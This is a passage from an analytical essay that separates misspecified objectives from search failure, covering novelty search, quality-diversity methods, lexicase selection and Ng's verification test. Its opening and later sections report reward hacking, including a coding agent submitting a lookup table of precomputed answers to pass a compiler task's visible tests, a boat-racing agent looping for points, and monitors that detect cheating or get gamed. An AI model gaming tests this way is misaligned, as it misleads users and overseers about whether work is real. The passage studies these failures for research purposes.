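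The reference program passes every visible test, so the intended outcome does get the top visible score. But programs that don't properly solve the task can get it too, just as the flipped block scores the same as the stacked one. Once a program passes all the visible tests, the score can't guide further search towards a sounder one. Before that point, the score can lead the search to a worse program. In one AIDE run on the task of writing a C compiler, Codex produced a genuine compiler that passed about half the visible tests. It later produced a 2,900-line lookup table that matched the visible test programs to answers computed in advance with an existing compiler, and AIDE selected the table. If the search had stopped earlier, it would have returned the genuine compiler, just as the corridor climber returned a better result when halted at position 4.

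### Gaming or inability?

A finding by Zhao and colleagues fits badly with the idea that stronger optimisers game more. They ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests, so they had larger gaps between the two.

The simplest explanation is that much of the gap isn't gaming. These four programs from the study have very different histories:

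| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine C compiler, later discarded | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table in place of a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The lookup table is a hack under any definition, but the database is harder to classify. Each of its handlers works, but they share no record of tables and columns, so queries that combine features fail. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking here, and that such failures are far more common than deliberate exploits. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that any positive gap reflects gaming. The database counts as gaming under the 2020 definition, since it passes the visible tests without being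 a working database, but it looks more like a suboptimal solution under Krakovna's 2018 remark.

Claude's C Compiler is a clearer example, because its developers never optimised it against SpecBench's tests. They used a different suite, which checks that valid programs compile correctly. Almost all of the compiler's failures were cases where it accepted invalid code. Zhao and colleagues count this as gaming the suite the developers used, but it would be equally fair to say that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid code.

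The most informative experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents had been able to do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. On those tasks the agents probably lacked the ability, which a better score can't supply. A stronger model helps in those cases because it is more likely to write a sound program, whereas more search steps with the same model mostly produce similar programs.

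Other researchers look for signs of cheating in the solutions themselves instead of inferring it from a gap between visible and hidden test results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. It uses a monitor to inspect each solution for signs such as values copied from the visible tests. It then calculates the share of cheating among the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any would otherwise appear never to cheat.

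*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places the solution or the tests where an agent working at a command line can find them, and records whether the agent opens them. Every recorded hack is real, but the rates are a lower bound, since agents may cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't track. An agent that copied a leaked solution would pass both of SpecBench's test sets and show no gap, so the gap can miss gaming as well as overstate it. Zhao and colleagues add that even a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, because the held-out tests are finite.

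## What does novelty search do, and which failure did its experiments test?

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, which selects for new behaviour instead of a high score. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal are hard to identify in advance, so they used novelty as a stand-in for them and treated any candidate that did something new as a starting point for further search.

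### The algorithm

The designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. Lehman and Stanley point out that this makes the problem much smaller. The number of neural networks that could steer the robot has no practical limit, but all those that steer it to the same corner count as one behaviour, and a walled maze has a limited number of places to stop.

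The search runs each new candidate, records its behaviour x, and finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an *archive* of earlier ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance to those k neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. A behaviour goes into the archive if its novelty is above a threshold. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation, and mutation and crossover work as usual. The definition has hardly changed since. For example, *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same average and the same kind of threshold.

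For an invented example, let k be 2 and use the square of the straight-line distance, as the maze experiments did. Four earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 0). The goal is at (1, 2), just behind a wall. Two new robots finish their runs:

| | Robot P | Robot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Squared distances to the four earlier robots | 2, 1, 1, 10 | 25, 18, 20, 9 |
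| Two smallest | 1, 1 | 9, 18 |
| Novelty | 1 | 13.5 |
| Distance to the goal | 1 | 3.2 |

A search guided by distance to the goal would rank P, which is up against the wall, above Q, while novelty search ranks Q higher. This higher ranking isn't evidence that Q leads to the goal, because the novelty score contains no information about where the goal is.

An endpoint also becomes less novel as more robots stop near it. Suppose Q enters the archive and another robot stops at (4, 2). A third robot that stops at (4, 3) is then at distances 0 and 1 from these two neighbours, so its novelty is only 0.5. A dead end near the goal, however, keeps its high objective score no matter how many robots end up there. Because novelty falls with repetition, novelty search avoids settling in a local optimum of the objective.

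Researchers disagree about what the archive contributes. Lehman and Stanley designed it to keep the search from returning to behaviours it had already explored. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that returning is often desirable and that the archive can even make it possible. They say a key effect of the archive is to offset biases in exploration, which arise partly from poor measures of behaviour.

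Novelty search has no natural end, so Lehman and Stanley still check every candidate against the goal and stop when one meets it. If a task has no definite point of success, someone has to make a *final choice* of one result from everything the search has produced. In the experiments below, the researchers used the original objective to make that choice.

Many later methods select parents using the objective as well as novelty. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) therefore distinguishes pure novelty search from novelty-augmented optimisation, which selects on a weighted sum of novelty and the objective. Some of the strongest results for novelty come from such mixtures.

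### Two mazes

In their 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. The robot had six sensors that detected nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A run counted as a success if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

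The experiments compared three ways of choosing parents, with all other settings the same. One used the robot's distance from the goal when its time ran out, one used the novelty of its stopping place, and one chose at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run, where an evaluation is one robot's attempt.

| Parents chosen by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: mean evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
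|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

The medium maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal. Search guided by distance to the goal and search guided by novelty both solved it every time, so neither left any search error. Novelty search was faster, needing about a third as many evaluations, though individual runs varied a great deal. Distance also did much better than random choice, so the distance score was still useful despite the dead ends.

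In the hard maze, a robot has to pass through areas much further from the goal before it can reach it. Selecting robots by their distance to the goal did no better there than selecting them at random. NEAT was able to produce a good enough network, since it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with the same settings when it selected for novelty. It already included fitness sharing, but this didn't make selecting by distance work.

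Novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average when it solved the hard maze. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to its 250 latest entries, novelty search solved the maze in all 40 runs with about as many evaluations, so it didn't need a long memory in this maze. They also report that Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 without NEAT's protection of genetic diversity. Selecting for novelty alone was fastest, while combining it with the objective gave more exact solutions.

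These results have two limits. The robots could sense the direction of the goal in every condition, so novelty search removed the goal from selection but not from the robots' inputs. Novelty search's advantage also depends on the maze and the behaviour description, and it largely vanished when the researchers removed two of the outer walls.

### Walking on two legs

In the second test, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Its network received only two inputs, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective was the squared distance from the starting point. For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so that two gaits that reached the same place in different ways could count as different.

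Nearly all early controllers fall over. A controller that swings its legs rhythmically may be a stepping stone to walking, but if it falls sooner than a stiff one, it scores lower on the objective. Novelty search can keep it because it falls in a new way.

Over 50 runs, walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from objective-driven search. The best novelty search walker covered 13.7 metres, and the best objective-driven one covered 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

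This failure is easier to diagnose than that of Karl Sims's falling creatures, because a 13.7-metre walk scores far higher than any of the short gaits. The short gaits were therefore local optima. The candidates that score best do walk, so the loss was search error.

The improvement is smaller than in the hard maze. Since a 13.7-metre gait exists, the average search error, measured in metres walked, was at least 10.8 with the objective and at least 9.7 with novelty. Selecting for novelty therefore reduced the error by at most about 11%. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not select for refinements to a solution once it finds one, so they suggest using an ordinary objective for that step.

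### A humanoid and a trap

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried novelty on larger networks. They started from evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well. They compared four versions:

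- Reward only is the original method.
- Novelty only replaces the reward with the novelty score.
- The equal mix gives reward and novelty the same weight throughout.
- The adaptive mix starts with reward only, adds weight to novelty whenever progress stalls, and shifts back towards reward when progress resumes.

The three versions with novelty each trained five networks that shared one archive. All four versions, including the one that never used reward to train, returned the network with the highest reward found during training.

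In one test, a simulated humanoid was rewarded for the distance it travelled forward, but had to get past a three-sided enclosure a short distance in front of it. The reward-only version walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. The novelty-only version avoided getting stuck but made slow progress because it explored in every direction. The equal mix did better than either, and the adaptive mix did best. The adaptive mix walked into the enclosure at first, put more and more weight on novelty until it got out, and then went back to pursuing reward.

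Conti and colleagues also ran the humanoid without a trap, rewarding it for walking in any direction. Novelty alone still taught it to walk, even though it ignores reward, but reward alone did better. The equal mix also did worse than reward alone, while the adaptive mix roughly matched reward alone. One reason is that the behaviour description recorded only the humanoid's final position, while the reward also depended on factors such as energy use and the force of impacts, so novelty search did not favour improvements in those.

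The same trade-off appeared across 12 Atari games. These are the median scores for five of them:

| Game | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Gravitar | 1,129.4 | 527.5 | 732.9 | 1,140.9 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

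In Seaquest, the reward-only agent dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. An agent that surfaces gives up points at first but can play for much longer. The novelty-only agent learned to surface in all five runs, but it scored only slightly higher than the reward-only agent because it was poor at shooting. The adaptive mix got stuck like the reward-only agent, but it matched the equal mix when it adjusted its weights five times as often.

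Conti and colleagues had seen reward-only search get stuck early in five of the games, including Seaquest and Frostbite. An equal mix of reward and novelty beat it in all five but did worse in the other games, except Montezuma's Revenge, where no version scored. Novelty alone beat reward alone in only two of the 12 games, even though several had been chosen because reward-only search got stuck in them. So abandoning the reward reduced search error in a few cases and increased it in most.

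Newer work on search with language models also suggests that variety is not valuable in itself. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared runs of evolutionary search in which a language model proposed the changes. The novelty of the proposals had almost no relation to final performance, while the frequency of small improvements predicted it well. These correlations across runs don't test the effect of selecting for novelty, so they don't rule out a benefit on a deceptive problem.

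### Novelty search on a small budget

A simulated maze run takes little compute, so a search can use 35,000 of them, but laboratory experiments and detailed physical simulations take too much time or money to run that often. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024) adapted novelty search to these cases in *BEACON* by adding a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untried candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

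At each step, BEACON draws one plausible version of the relationship between candidates and outcomes from the model and uses it to predict each candidate's outcome. It scores a candidate's novelty as the average distance from that prediction to the ten nearest past outcomes, and runs only the candidate with the highest score. For past outcomes it uses the model's smoothed estimates, because random measurement error can make an old behaviour look new. In a test with added noise, a variant that used the raw measurements found fewer distinct behaviours, and the difference grew with the noise.

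One of BEACON's tests was again a deceptive maze, in which a controller with eight adjustable numbers had to steer a ball to a target within 300 time steps. BEACON was the only method that solved it in all 20 repetitions. It beat expected improvement, a standard method that picks the candidate with the largest predicted gain in reward. It also beat evolutionary novelty search, so on a small budget, the way a method searches for novelty matters too. Expected improvement was the only reward-driven method in the comparison, however, and one with better exploration might have done better.

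Tang and colleagues also searched databases of materials and molecules for as wide a range of outcomes as possible. One database held 98,000 porous crystals that differ in how much hydrogen they can store. The researchers divided the range of storage capacities into 25 intervals, and BEACON reached all of them. These results show that BEACON explores efficiently, but they don't show whether novelty helps a search reach some other goal, because coverage was itself the aim.

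The method depends on its model. Tang and colleagues note that if a rare outcome occurs only in a tiny region and nearby results give no sign of it, no search guided by such a model can reliably find it with few evaluations.

### When diversity provably helps

The experiments leave open whether diversity can be proved to help. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that it can help on two kinds of problem. They compared MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate in each, with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the same number of candidates but compares them all on score alone.

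One of their problems can be restated with roads. Suppose 11 towns lie west of a river and 19 lie east of it, and a road connects every western town to every eastern one. The task is to choose at most 11 towns so that as many roads as possible touch a chosen town. Choosing all 11 western towns covers all 209 roads. Choosing 11 eastern towns covers only 121, but it is a trap:

| Eastern towns swapped for western ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
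|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads covered | 121 | 119 | 119 | 121 | 125 | 209 |

A search that holds only sets of 11 eastern towns has to swap at least four towns at once to improve. MAP-Elites, with one cell for each number of towns chosen, can instead build up from a single town. The best single town is a western one, which has 19 roads, while each eastern town has 11. Adding western towns one at a time from there reaches all 209 roads. The small sets along the way score much lower than 11 eastern towns, but MAP-Elites keeps them because it compares them only with sets of the same size.

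Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites always reaches at least about 63% of the best possible coverage in an expected time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. For the score-only algorithm, they found cases like this one where the expected time to get much beyond half of the best possible coverage grows exponentially. This doesn't establish that a typical run of the score-only algorithm fails, because the proof relies on starting populations that are extremely unlikely but so bad that they dominate the average.

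Other proofs also depend on the cells matching the structure of the problem. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) showed that MAP-Elites can efficiently find the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points if it sorts candidate networks into cells by their number of separate pieces. In *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity*, Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2025) studied the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, with one cell for each pair. A shortest path in one cell can become the shortest path for another pair when the search adds a link to it or joins it to a second path. But they write that when and why such methods work is still not well understood.

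All of these proofs concern methods that still use the score within each cell. Wiegand (2023), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, found that simplified versions of pure novelty search converge to an archive spread evenly over the space of behaviours. This coverage gives some reason to expect that a search will come close to any goal the behaviour description can represent, but not that it will get there sooner than a search for the goal itself.

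### Which error the experiments measured

Wherever the researchers compared novelty or diversity with an objective, they judged success by the same goal that the objective expressed:

| Experiment | Score in the objective-driven search | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley's mazes | Closeness to the goal | Finishing within five units of the goal |
| Lehman and Stanley's biped | Squared distance walked | Distance walked |
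| Conti and colleagues' humanoid | Reward | The same reward |
| Tang and colleagues' maze | Share of the distance to the target covered | The same share |
| Qian and colleagues' coverage problem | Number of items covered | The same number, as a share of the best possible |

In each case, the candidate with the highest score was also the best by the measure of success. The specification error was therefore zero whichever search method was used, and the difference between 39 solved mazes and 3 is entirely a difference in search error. This is a sensible way to test for deception, because a flawed goal would have made the results harder to interpret. But it means the experiments provide no evidence for or against the idea that novelty search helps with a misspecified objective.

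In the six-position corridor, a novelty search that describes behaviour by position will eventually visit every position on either landscape. If the experimenter then picks the position with the highest score, the result is position 5 both times. On landscape A, that is the best position, and the search has beaten the hill climber that got stuck at position 0. On landscape B, position 5 is worth nothing, but judging by the score, as the experiments above did, would count both searches as equally successful.

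The maze experiments had the same limitation, because they judged success only by a robot's final position. A robot that slipped through a wall because of a simulator bug would have counted as successful. There is no sign that this happened, and Lehman and Stanley report that successful robots typically drove directly through the maze. Testing whether novelty search produces fewer exploits would require a task whose score has a known flaw and a separate measure of quality, such as the held-out tests that Zhao and colleagues used for coding agents.

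## Do the arguments against objectives cover both failures?

The novelty experiments all used tasks with a correct score, but their designers drew conclusions about objectives in general. Lehman and Stanley (2011) state these conclusions most fully in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a book chapter that accompanied their journal paper on the mazes and the biped. They hypothesize that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves".

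### The argument in steps

1. A fitness score is only a heuristic. A change can raise a candidate's score and still take the search further from its goal.
2. This happens because the stepping stones to a goal may not resemble it. Humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors.
3. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the right stepping stones.
4. Methods that keep the score and try to work around its faults sometimes help, but they don't cure a score that gives bad directions.
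5. A direct search for an ambitious goal will therefore probably end at a mediocre local optimum.
6. The processes that keep producing remarkable things, such as natural evolution, mathematics and technology, have no fixed final goal.
7. So it is sometimes better to ignore the objective and reward something else, such as novelty.

The best evidence for the second step comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by selecting among variants. They could start from any picture that someone else had published. Users had no common target, yet they arrived at recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, usually from ancestors that looked like something else. Woolley and Stanley then set finished pictures as objectives, and the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. A score for matching a picture is highest for the picture itself, so the failure was search error. The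 comparison is a little unfair, though, because the users only had to arrive at some recognisable picture, while the algorithm had to arrive at a particular one.

For the third step, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes whose shortest routes varied widely in length. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than selection by distance or random selection did. But all three methods did worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes above 80 steps. Novelty search and random selection don't use the score, so deception can't explain their decline. The experiment shows that distant goals are hard to reach, but it is weaker evidence that a misleading score is the reason.

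Lehman and Stanley's conclusion is modest. They warn that novelty search isn't simply "better" and say that the objective is only one of many kinds of information that can guide a search.

All seven steps are about reaching the goal, on the assumption that it is worth reaching and that the score would correctly identify it. Lehman and Stanley argue that a single fixed goal will either be deceptive, so that progress halts, or not very deceptive, so that innovation ends once the search reaches it. By that test, the climber on landscape B in the corridor example succeeds, although it goes straight to a position worth nothing.

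Lehman and Stanley come closest to discussing misspecified objectives in their remarks on natural evolution. Large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so reproduction, the nearest thing evolution has to a score, would be a misspecified objective for anyone who wanted complex animals. Lehman and Stanley find this encouraging. They think evolution succeeded because it explored many ways of life while optimising something largely unrelated to what makes its discoveries interesting. That may explain where interesting things come from, but it doesn't help a designer who wants one particular thing and has written the wrong score for it.

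### Two meanings of "objective"

Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that objectives are goals, which "describe where we want search to go", and that novelty isn't one because it favours no particular part of the search space. In most of their argument, however, "objective-based search" means choosing parents with a function that measures progress towards the goal. They distinguish the goal from the function in one sentence of the journal paper, where they warn that pursuing what seems "a reasonable objective" can produce "an unreasonable objective function".

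Other sentences conflate the two failures. The journal paper ends with the advice "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." But Lehman and Stanley kept the goal of getting a robot through the maze and only stopped using distance to choose parents.

If the objective function is a poor guide, a designer should stop selecting parents by it but can still use it for the final choice, whereas if the goal is wrong, the designer needs a different goal. The experiments support only the first conclusion. A reader who hears that "objectives" are the problem may accept both and then apply the lesson to an organisation that meets its targets easily but has bad targets.

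The book chapter also draws a broader conclusion that does drop the goal. Lehman and Stanley suggest that a search can either aim at something specific and not too ambitious, or discover many interesting things that nobody anticipated or even wanted. With no intended outcome, there is no U, so neither specification error nor search error is defined. There is then no standard for calling an objective misspecified, but people still have to judge what the search produces. In the journal paper, Lehman and Stanley concede that a novelty search could keep producing complex robots that stop at slightly different places in a maze, and that a human observer would find them "underwhelming".

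### Tests, schools and benchmarks

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), presented the argument to general readers and applied it to education and science funding. According to the publisher's description, they argue that great achievement can't be "bottled up into mechanical metrics". That phrase could describe either failure. A metric may be misspecified because it leaves out most of what makes an achievement great, or it may measure greatness accurately but be deceptive, and so useless for finding a way to it.

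People make both complaints about testing in schools. The complaint that tests are misspecified is a case of Campbell's law, which Donald Campbell formulated in 1979. *Holding Accountability to Account* quotes his claim that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, the more it is subject to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell worried that rewards and punishments lead people to appear more competent than they are, sometimes through fraud. A test is misspecified if a school can raise its results most easily by drilling pupils on likely questions.

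Stanley's public complaint about accountability is different. In a profile by the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2015), where he taught, he said that people had become afraid to let anyone do anything without knowing where it would lead. He thought they were wrong to see objectives as a "security blanket" against risk. This argument is about stepping stones, and it would apply even to an honest test that measured exactly the right things.

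The book's case study on AI research seems to follow the same argument. According to O'Reilly's *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine learning algorithms*, Stanley criticises journals and conferences for expecting new methods to beat existing ones on a benchmark or to come with theoretical guarantees. This excludes ideas that meet neither standard but could have led to something better.

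A school test can have both faults, and the two need different remedies. Unseen questions and audits make results harder to fake, but they don't help a pupil whose unusual project lowers this year's marks and proves valuable ten years later. Giving that pupil more freedom doesn't stop a school from cheating.

### From gamed proxies to deceptive objectives

The closing discussion of *AI Finds A Way* connects the two failures directly. After many accounts of systems that gamed their rewards or broke their constraints, Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman, argue that any workable approximation of "safe" or "aligned" will almost certainly be open to reward hacking. Automated overseers don't solve this, because they may game their own objectives or be defeated by the models they watch. Dharna and colleagues then say this problem with proxies echoes the 2015 book, which they summarise as claiming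 that objectives for hard enough tasks are "inherently deceptive and misaligned".

The claims that objectives are "misaligned" and that they are "deceptive" need separate evidence. Examples of gamed proxies support "misaligned", while the maze and Picbreeder results support "deceptive". An agent that finds a loophole isn't evidence of a deceptive objective, because it had no trouble raising its score. A robot stuck behind a wall isn't evidence of a misaligned one, because it hasn't exploited anything.

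Dharna and colleagues add, as a more fundamental point, that sticking strictly to even a carefully specified objective may inhibit the exploration that leads to discoveries. This is Lehman and Stanley's original claim, and it doesn't depend on gaming. None of this evidence shows that dropping the objective would also stop the gaming, though a reader could infer that because the point comes straight after the discussion of gamed proxies. Dharna and colleagues say they aim to build systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions", and checking for that requires some account of the intentions.

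The two groups also use different labels for nearly the same behaviour. Lehman and Stanley say that a biped rewarded for falling as far as possible is at a deceptive local optimum. Dharna and colleagues present Karl Sims's falling creatures as an example of reward hacking. Deception is the right label for the biped, since good walks outscored falls. Either label could fit Sims's creatures, because nobody knows whether a walker could have outscored them.

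### Merit and promise

A good reply in defence of treating the two failures as one is that both are measurement errors. A search uses its score to choose which candidates to build on and, at the end, to rate the finished results. Let a candidate's *merit* be its worth as a finished result, and its *promise* be the worth of the best result the search can still reach from it. A score can measure merit exactly and still be a bad measure of promise. In deception, the search uses a measure of merit where it needs a measure of promise.

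This fits Lehman and Stanley's description of novelty as a "proxy for stepping stones". On that view, novelty search replaces one rough estimate of promise with another.

In landscape A of the corridor example, positions 0 to 5 are worth 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 5. Suppose the climber is at position 2 and has three moves in total. After the first move it will have two left:

| | Move to position 1 | Move to position 3 |
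|---|---|---|
| Merit: worth of that position | 3 | 1 |
| Promise: best worth within two more moves | 4 | 5 |

A climber that follows merit goes left and ends at position 0, which is worth 4. One that works out the promise of each option before every move goes to positions 3, 4, and then 5, which is worth 5. The score accurately measured the merit of every position, but the first climber used it to judge promise.

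This diagnosis is convincing, since both failures come from relying on a number that measures the wrong thing. But they need different remedies, partly because a position's promise depends on the merit of the positions beyond it. On landscape B, the written score gives position 5 a 5, although it is worth 0. A climber that calculates promise perfectly from that score also goes to 3, 4 and 5, and ends with nothing.

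More search or larger moves can also make up for a poor estimate of promise on landscape A, but neither gives position 5 on landscape B any value.

For a hard problem, nobody can calculate exactly how promising a candidate is, because that would mean continuing the search from every candidate. Designers can only estimate promise or keep a wide range of candidates in case one turns out to matter. A better archive of candidates does not fix the measure of merit, because that requires finding out what people actually want and closing loopholes in the score.

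### One summed score or many

A single score may be a poor guide to promise because it adds too much together. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tested this in *Objectives Are All You Need* by splitting the score into parts. They chose each parent by *lexicase selection*, which puts the parts in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part, then the best of those on the second, and so on.

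In one task, a simulated robot had to reach the goal in a deceptive maze, and its reward at each step was how far it had moved towards the goal. Normally a search adds these rewards into one total. Boldi and colleagues divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 blocks and kept a separate total for each. Here is an invented case with four blocks, where one robot drives straight into a dead end and the other takes a detour:

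| Progress towards the goal in | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct robot | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Detour robot | −1 | −3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the search always picks the highest total, the detour robot never becomes a parent. The two robots tie on block 4, so under lexicase selection the result depends on which of the other three blocks comes first. Block 3 comes first a third of the time, and then the detour robot wins.

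In the real maze, lexicase selection with a single summed objective was the only method that failed to find a route to the goal. The versions with several objectives found one sooner than MAP-Elites did. The other main task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. Scoring a tour by the number of squares visited before the first mistake can be deceptive, because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. Boldi and colleagues did not compare lexicase selection with novelty search.

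The separate totals add up to the original score, so the best candidate by that score is unchanged. The gain therefore comes entirely from reduced search error, and the search selected only on objectives. Boldi and colleagues answer Lehman and Stanley's closing line by advising people to "decompose" their highest goals instead of abandoning them. The result counts against any claim that a search must drop the objective to escape deception, though Lehman and Stanley had already accepted that splitting a problem into several objectives can sometimes help.

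The evidence that summing caused the failure is weaker. With only one objective, lexicase selection makes the top scorer the parent every time, apart from ties, so the population quickly loses its variety. A summed score might do better with a selection method that doesn't always choose the top scorer. Boldi and colleagues credit the diversity that lexicase selection preserves. Their blocks also record where a robot has been, much like a behaviour description. But splitting the reward by time instead of by place worked about as well in the deceptive maze, so location can't be the whole explanation. The method also needs a score with parts to separate, and a reward given only on reaching the goal would leave very little to separate.

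A second version of the maze shows that splitting a score can't fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior. The reward was the negative of the energy the robot used, and Boldi and colleagues wanted a collection of robots that reached many different places while using little energy. The best possible total is 0, which a robot can get by standing still, and every method found it very quickly. This didn't matter for their purpose, because they also measured how well the robots covered the maze. But an engineer who wanted a delivery robot and took the top scorer would get one that never moved. Dividing the score into 64 blocks wouldn't change that, since standing still also earns the maximum of 0 in every block.

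## How can one tell which failure has occurred?

Improving the search algorithm, the usual response to a bad result, is wasted effort if the objective is at fault. One can often tell which failure occurred by taking a solution that is clearly better than the search's result and scoring it with the written objective. If it scores higher than the result, the search failed to find it. If it scores lower, the objective is wrong.

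### The comparison test

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide to building machine-learning systems, describes an "Optimization Verification test" for telling the two failures apart. Its first example is a speech recogniser that can score any transcript by its estimated probability given the recording. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so the system uses *beam search*, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the best few at each step. Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots". An engineer then scores both sentences. If the correct one scores higher, beam search missed it, and keeping more candidates might help. Otherwise, the scoring model needs work. Ng also blames the scoring model for a tie, because a good model would score the correct sentence higher.

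A single error is weak evidence about a whole system, so Ng recommends repeating the test on many errors. If the scoring function causes 95% of them, even a perfect search would remove only about 5%.

Ng also applies the test to reinforcement learning. In his example, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise for emergencies. The reward depends on factors such as smoothness and landing accuracy, with perhaps −1,000 for a crash. Suppose the program's landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. The engineer calculates the reward for both flights. If the pilot's flight gets a higher reward, the learning algorithm is at fault because it failed to find a better-scoring flight. If the program's flight gets an equal or higher reward, the reward strikes the wrong balance between comfort and accuracy. The test works even with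 an imperfect pilot, as long as the pilot flies better than the program.

Ng's lecture slides on the same helicopter, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, add a check to do first. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is at fault. This is also a misspecified objective in the broad sense, because the search was optimizing a score computed in a simulation that doesn't match the real world.

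The test gives a clear answer in the case of a boat-racing game. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward and assuming that points would reflect progress in the race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The human players were better at racing and scored less, so the objective was wrong. The researchers also reported that no normal run of the course could match the agent's score, so even a better racer would not have beaten it.

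### What each answer proves

The six-position corridor gives the expected answers, plus one that is easy to misread. The climber starts at position 2 each time.

| Landscape | Result of the search | Known better position | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Position 0 (score 4, worth 4) | Position 5 (score 5, worth 5) | Search |
| B | Position 5 (score 5, worth 0) | Position 4 (score 4, worth 4) | Objective |
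| B, stopped after one move | Position 3 (score 3, worth 3) | Position 4 (score 4, worth 4) | Search |

In the last row, the test correctly shows that the search stopped too early, but an engineer who responds by letting it run will get position 5, which is worth nothing. When the better solution scores higher, that proves the search missed the top score, but not that the top-scoring solution is good.

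Finding an outcome that scores lower but is worth more shows that the objective is flawed, but not that the flaw caused the loss. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 1 for each room, although its owner cares most about the kitchen, and it cleans the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen would have scored less but been worth more, so the objective ranks these two outcomes wrongly. Cleaning all three rooms would have scored more and been worth more, so the search also failed. The whole loss is search error, because the highest-scoring outcome, cleaning all three rooms, is also the best one for the owner.

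The quality of the known solution therefore matters. If it is the best possible solution and still doesn't outscore the search's result, the objective is misspecified or has a tie for the top score. If it is merely better than the search's result and doesn't outscore it, the test has found a pair that the score ranks wrongly, and almost every proxy has such pairs. Ng rightly claims only that the test can indicate whether the search or the objective is more promising to work on.

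### Search errors and model errors in translation

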